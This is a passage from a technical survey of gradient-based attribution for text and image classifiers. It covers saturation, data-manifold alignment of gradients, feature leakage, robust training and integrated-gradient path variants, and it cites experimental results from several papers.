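Repetition makes this more likely. If a review also contained "terrible", and the two words together raised $u$ to 6, removing either one alone would lower the logit by only 0.02. The gradient and the removal test would both give each word a low score, even though the prediction depends on the pair.

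The second derivatives determine the size of the error. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the input when we remove a word, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives at a certain point between the original and the changed text. If the function is smooth, the difference between the actual change in output and the gradient's estimate is exactly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\Delta^\top H \Delta\bigr| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|H\|\,\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

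where $\|H\|$ is the strongest curvature in any direction. *HETA* proves this for the log-probability of a token, taking the gradient at the text with the words removed, and the same argument works from the original text. The bound grows with the square of the distance, so a gradient can be accurate for small changes and still fail for whole words. It can also be far too pessimistic. For "awful" in the example, it allows an error of 13.9, while the actual error is 3.9.

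*HETA* also states a lower bound: the error is at least $\frac{1}{2}\mu\|\Delta\|_2^2$ if the curvature in every principal direction is at least $\mu$ in absolute value. This is true only if the function curves the same way in every direction. For $\frac{1}{2}(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$, the curvature is 1 along $x_1$ and −1 along $x_2$, so a step of (1, 1) has no error. The upper bound isn't guaranteed for every network either, because ReLU networks are not smooth. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the error comes from the kinks where the slope changes suddenly.

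Integrated gradients can correct for saturation because they also use gradients from the path between a reference input and the actual text. In the example, the path for "awful" passes through values of $u$ at which $\tanh$ is still steep, so the word gets its full 3.98. The method fails if the function is flat along the whole path. With the ReLU function above, a path from (−1, −1) to (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of zero.

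Comparing integrated gradients with gradient × input is therefore a rough test for saturation, since the two methods differ only in the averaging when the reference is all-zero embeddings. Integrated gradients consistently did best for the BERT classifiers in *GECOBench*, which fits the idea that curvature matters in those classifiers. For a small network with one attention layer, gradient × input did best. In the mixed-document test on recurrent networks, averaging made little difference, so saturation was probably not the main problem.

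A saturated word has a small gradient but a large effect when we replace or remove it, whereas a word with a large off-manifold gradient may have no effect at all. The two problems can also reinforce each other, because if the network's response to all the decisive words has levelled off, even a little leftover noise from other parts of the network could determine which words have the largest gradients.

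### What projecting the gradient can fix

If we knew the data subspace, we could project the gradient onto it and rank the words by the projected gradient. This would remove the leftover weights in directions in which the data don't vary, along with the noise that Melamed and Caruana describe.

Projecting the gradient onto the data subspace would not remove suppressors. The gradient (1, −1) in the first example already lies within that subspace, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Only a projection onto the signal manifold, the part of the data's variation that carries information about the label, would reduce it to (1, 0).

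Estimating the subspace with PCA could even make things worse. Suppose $z$ has a variance of 1 and $n$ a variance of 20. The first principal component, roughly $x_1 + x_2$, then accounts for 98.8 percent of the variance. An analyst who kept only enough components to explain 95 percent of the variance would discard the second, which is almost exactly the difference $x_1 - x_2$ that the classifier uses. Projection would then shorten the gradient from 1.41 to 0.02.

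The projection would remove the shared part of the logits only where it is off-manifold. The rest would stay, because real changes to the text can raise or lower all the logits together. Using the probability gradient removes the shared part in every direction, without requiring knowledge of the data subspace.

Projection can't correct for saturation or curvature, because it can't lengthen a gradient. A decisive word might still move up the ranking if the words above it ranked high because of off-manifold noise. But if its gradient is zero, it will stay at the bottom, and only a larger change to the text, such as replacing the word, can reveal its effect.

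## What image models show about gradients and the data manifold

Image classifiers provide more direct evidence than text classifiers because researchers can estimate the tangent space of the data manifold at an image and measure how much of the gradient lies in it.

### How much of a gradient lies on the manifold

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues estimated tangent spaces with autoencoders. An autoencoder has one network that compresses an image into $k$ numbers and another, the decoder, that rebuilds the image from them. A small change to one of these numbers moves the rebuilt image in some direction, and the $k$ directions span the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues trained their classifiers on the decoders' images, so the data lay on the estimated manifolds.

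They then measured what fraction of the gradient's length remains after projection onto the tangent space:

$$\text{fraction} = \frac{\|g^{\text{on}}\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

Even a random vector has some projection onto the tangent space. For an image with $d$ pixel values and a $k$-dimensional tangent space, the projection is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ times as long as the vector. For one dataset of generated digits, $d = 1{,}024$ and $k = 10$, so the chance level is about 0.10.

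On these digits, the on-manifold part of the raw gradient had an average of 0.31 of the gradient's norm. Squaring this gives about 10 percent of the squared norm, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. The gradient was clearly related to the data, since each tangent direction had, on average, about eleven times as much squared gradient as each perpendicular direction. It was still mostly off-manifold because there were about a hundred times as many perpendicular directions.

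The raw gradient had the lowest fraction on all six datasets, which included photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Integrated gradients, gradient × input and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, all did better. Gradient × input reached 0.40 on the generated digits. It multiplies each pixel by its derivative and returns an image of scores. This removes most of the gradient in the digits' black background, which may explain part of the improvement. For a word, gradient × input is a single number, so it has no direction to compare with a tangent space.

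People also preferred the better-aligned explanations. In one task, they judged that gradient × input highlighted the object better than the raw gradient in 217 comparisons, and that the raw gradient did better in 36. These judgements measure how plausible the explanations look. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector from the tangent space looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the classifier, so they treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

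During training, the fraction started at chance level, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. If the off-manifold gradient kept its starting value, the decline means that the on-manifold gradient shrank. In a network with several layers, training could also have increased the off-manifold gradient.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier's gradients align with the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove this using data on a closed curve that runs along the first coordinate for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The label is the sign of the first coordinate. A perfectly accurate classifier can have all its gradients along that coordinate, so about half of them are perpendicular to the curve. Those gradients are off-manifold but still point in the direction that separates the classes.

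Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, found even weaker alignment in two face-recognition networks, with fractions of about 0.15 and 0.18, only slightly above chance. When they trained a network to align its gradients with the tangent space, the fraction rose from 0.18 to 0.41, but test accuracy fell from 96.5 to 91.8 percent.

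All these numbers depend on the autoencoder. The analyst chooses $k$, and a larger $k$ raises the chance level. The best image generators need a $k$ close to $d$, and with $k$ that large, even a random vector would have a fraction near 1.

### Retraining on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels

A gradient can be mostly off-manifold and still rank the pixels well. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the ranking itself with a method called DiffROAR:

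1. Train a classifier and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their derivatives.
2. Keep the top $k$ percent of pixels in every image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on these images.
3. Do the same with the bottom $k$ percent.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the network trained on bottom-ranked pixels from that of the network trained on top-ranked pixels.

A positive result means that pixels with large gradients are more informative about the label than pixels with small gradients. A random ranking gives zero on average. The new networks train on masked images, which avoids the problem in ordinary deletion tests that masked inputs are unfamiliar to the network.

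The result was positive at every $k$ below 100 percent for a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers. It was no better than a random ranking's for a simple network trained on pictures of clothing. For two larger convolutional networks trained on photographs of objects, it was negative when $k$ was below about 40 percent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative.

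Adversarially trained networks, however, had positive results on all four datasets. Adversarial training uses inputs with small changes chosen to maximize error, which makes the network less sensitive to such changes. With 20 percent of the pixels, three other convolutional designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training.

DiffROAR measures how informative the pixels are for a new network, while faithfulness concerns what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the two networks learn the same features. The test also can't rank pixels that all carry the same information.

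### Leakage from other images

To remove this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the location of the evidence is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a pattern that is the same in every image. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

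The networks classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly, and blanking out the fixed pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet after standard training, the gradients highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the top block. They call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

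A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, its sign gives the label, and all the others are 0. The classifier

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

is always right, and its derivative is 1 for each of the first five inputs. The gradient correctly ignores the last five but can't identify which of the first five determined the label. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks trained indefinitely. The gradient can have the same length in every block where evidence sometimes appears, and be exactly zero in the blocks that contain only noise.

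Unlike leftover starting weights, leakage is learned from the data. The fixed pattern in BlockMNIST never varies, so at any one image, changes to it are outside the tangent space and the gradient along them is off-manifold. But other images have a digit in the same place, so training still adjusts the corresponding weights.

The same thing could happen in text. A word like "awful" can appear almost anywhere in a review, so a classifier has to respond to it at many positions. The gradient at "the" might then be large because moving its embedding towards "awful" would change the logit. If so, the gradient norm would reflect the effect of words that could replace "the", rather than how much "the" contributed. Retrained networks would probably have similar gradients at that position, and projecting the gradient onto the data subspace would not remove it. This is an extrapolation, since Shah and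 colleagues tested only images.

Changing the explanation method may not be enough either. On BlockMNIST, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also highlighted the fixed pattern, though none of them did so for adversarially trained networks.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether random starting weights were the cause by comparing networks' gradients before and after training on four datasets. The gradients after training were at least ten times larger and uncorrelated with those before, so they conclude that the starting weights have little influence.

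This is evidence against leftover weights as the main cause in these networks, but it has two limits. First, training also changes the later layers, which can rescale and mix the contribution of unchanged first-layer weights so that it no longer resembles the original gradient. Second, the standard training settings included L2 regularisation and momentum, which over 100 passes through a dataset of 50,000 images would shrink the starting weights in unused directions to less than 1 percent of their original size. The test is therefore weak evidence about networks trained briefly or without regularisation.

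### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why robust training improves gradients. They compare how much a model's output changes under random noise $u$ and under $u_{\text{off}}$, the part of that noise perpendicular to the tangent space. A model is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + u) - f(x)]^2} \le \rho$$

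Its gradient is on-manifold aligned to degree $\rho$ if

$$\frac{\|g^{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2} \le \rho$$

For very small noise, the two conditions are equivalent. To first order, the noise $u$ changes the output by $g \cdot u$. If the coordinates of the noise are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $(g \cdot u)^2$ is $\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2$. Perpendicular noise changes the output only through the off-manifold gradient, so the corresponding average is $\sigma^2\|g^{\text{off}}\|_2^2$. Dividing one average by the other cancels $\sigma^2$ and turns the first ratio into the second. For larger noise, the equivalence also depends on how strongly the model and the manifold curve.

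A gradient penalty adds $\lambda\|g\|_2^2$ to the training loss. The penalty treats all directions alike, but by Pythagoras' theorem we can split it:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\|g^{\text{on}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|g^{\text{off}}\|_2^2$$

A network can classify the data only if its output changes along the manifold. Shrinking the on-manifold gradient therefore raises the loss, while shrinking the off-manifold gradient doesn't, because no training example depends on it. A weak gradient penalty should therefore act mainly off the manifold. L2 regularisation relies on the same difference but shrinks the weights, whereas a gradient penalty also accounts for any amplification by later layers. Srinivas and colleagues note that this argument is not a rigorous proof. It assumes that the network can adjust the two gradients separately, which may not be possible on a strongly curved manifold.

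They tested it on a standard convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an autoencoder with 128 dimensions. They trained networks with gradient penalties, random noise or adversarial examples, and varied the strength of each. All three methods produced the same three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size.
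- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed, and the network is still accurate.
- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls too, and accuracy drops steeply with it.

The gradients looked most like natural image structure in the middle regime. Srinivas and colleagues measured this by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, using an automatic measure of visual similarity. This comparison tests how plausible the gradients look. The sensitivity measurements don't depend on appearance, so they are stronger evidence that robust training reduces off-manifold gradients.

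### The gradients of an ideal classifier

Srinivas and colleagues also derived what the gradients of the best possible classifier would look like. This classifier, known as the Bayes-optimal classifier, knows the exact probability of every input under every class. If the classes are equally common, its gradient for class $i$ is

$$\nabla \log P_i = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j P_j \, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

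Each term on the right describes how the data density changes. Srinivas and colleagues treat these terms as tangent to the data manifold, which implies that the gradient of the ideal classifier is also tangent.

Like Kindermans and colleagues, they divide each input into a signal and a distractor. In a photograph of a bird, the distractor might be the background. If the distractor contributes the same vector to every term, the weighted average also contains that vector, because the probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting the average from the first term therefore cancels the distractor and leaves only the signal part. The ideal classifier's gradient then lies on the signal manifold, which is narrower than the data manifold. Even the on-manifold gradient would be too broad a target for explanations, since the data can vary in many ways that don't affect the label.

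Srinivas and colleagues assume only that the distractor is independent of the label, which is too weak for the theorem to hold. A suppressor variable meets this condition, but the ideal classifier still depends on it, as in the earlier example where the best classifier was $x_1 - x_2$. The theorem holds if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class.

Their experiment used a distractor of this simpler kind, a letter "A" placed above or below each handwritten digit. They added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to it. The letter contains no noise that could help decode the digit, so the experiment doesn't show how robust training affects suppressors.

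### Robust training for text

The equivalence between robustness and alignment requires only a gradient and a set of on-manifold directions, so it also holds for word embeddings in a flat subspace. Alignment is harder to measure for text than for images, because a decoder that produces embeddings would fill the gaps between words with points that no text can reach. We could use PCA instead, but the chance level would be high. If the subspace had the 6,000 of 32,000 dimensions that Melamed and Caruana found for film reviews, a random vector would already have a fraction of 0.43 of its length in it.

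Robust training is easier to transfer to text, although the kind of perturbation matters. Training on inputs with words swapped for other real words keeps every input within the span of the embeddings, so it can't directly reduce gradients perpendicular to that span. Penalizing the gradient or training on embeddings perturbed in arbitrary directions can reduce them directly.

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, combined both methods in BERT classifiers and also trained the classifiers' attention to match integrated gradients. The table compares gradient × input with a random ranking in deletion tests on three review datasets. "Keep" measures how well the prediction holds up when only the top-ranked words remain, and "remove" measures how far it falls without them. Higher scores are better for both.

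| Dataset and ranking | Keep, ordinary training | Keep, robust training | Remove, ordinary training | Remove, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, gradient × input | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| SST, random | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| IMDB, gradient × input | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| IMDB, random | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Yelp, gradient × input | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
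| Yelp, random | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

After ordinary training, gradient × input was barely better than random at choosing words to keep. Robust training widened its lead over random on all three datasets and in both tests, while changing the classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, by less than one point. But on two of three additional datasets, all made up of Amazon reviews, the "remove" score fell after robust training.

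Most of the improvement seems to come from the robustness methods. Li, He and colleagues tested each component on SST with DeepLift, which scores words by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input. The "keep" score was 0.42 after ordinary training, 0.42 with only the attention training and 0.64 with only the robustness methods.

These results don't show that the cause was a smaller off-manifold gradient. Li, He and colleagues did not split the gradients into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and the cause may instead be that a robust classifier behaves more predictably when words are missing. They also did not evaluate the gradient norm as a way to rank words, so it is unclear whether robust training would move irrelevant words down that ranking.

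### Attribution paths near the data

Another remedy is to compute the gradients at different points, without changing the classifier. Integrated gradients uses gradients along a straight line, but most points on that line don't correspond to real data. For images, *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the line with a geodesic, the shortest path along an estimated data manifold. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also uses geodesics, but derives them from the gradients of the model being explained. This avoids a separate generative model, but the path may not stay near the data.

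Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, adapted the idea to text by choosing intermediate points close to the embeddings of real words. Their path can stray far from the straight line between the reference and the target. To avoid this, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, space points evenly along the line and pick a word near each one. They then adjust each word's embedding so that every coordinate moves steadily from the reference to the target, so the final points are close to word embeddings but usually don't match them exactly.

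Sinha Roy and Kundu compared the three methods by hiding the top 20 percent of words and measuring how far the prediction fell. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average fall on SST2 was 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.301 for Sanyal and Ren's method and 0.389 for their own. With BERT on IMDB, the figures were 0.145, 0.141 and 0.191. Part of the gain may come from the reference input, since they used the embedding of BERT's mask token while Sanyal and Ren used padding.

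The new paths also introduce numerical errors. The scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the reference. The median error was 15 to 31 percent for Sinha Roy and Kundu's method, compared with 30 to 110 percent for Sanyal and Ren's.

Even if each point is close to a real word, the words together may not form a sensible sentence. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) addresses this by moving one word's embedding at a time along a straight line and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The moving embedding still passes through points that correspond to no word.

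None of these paths is needed to remove the perpendicular gradients in Melamed and Caruana's theory. Integrated gradients already exclude them if the reference and the real embedding both lie in the data subspace, because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. Paths near real words address a different problem. A network may respond strangely to points between words, even when those points lie in the subspace.
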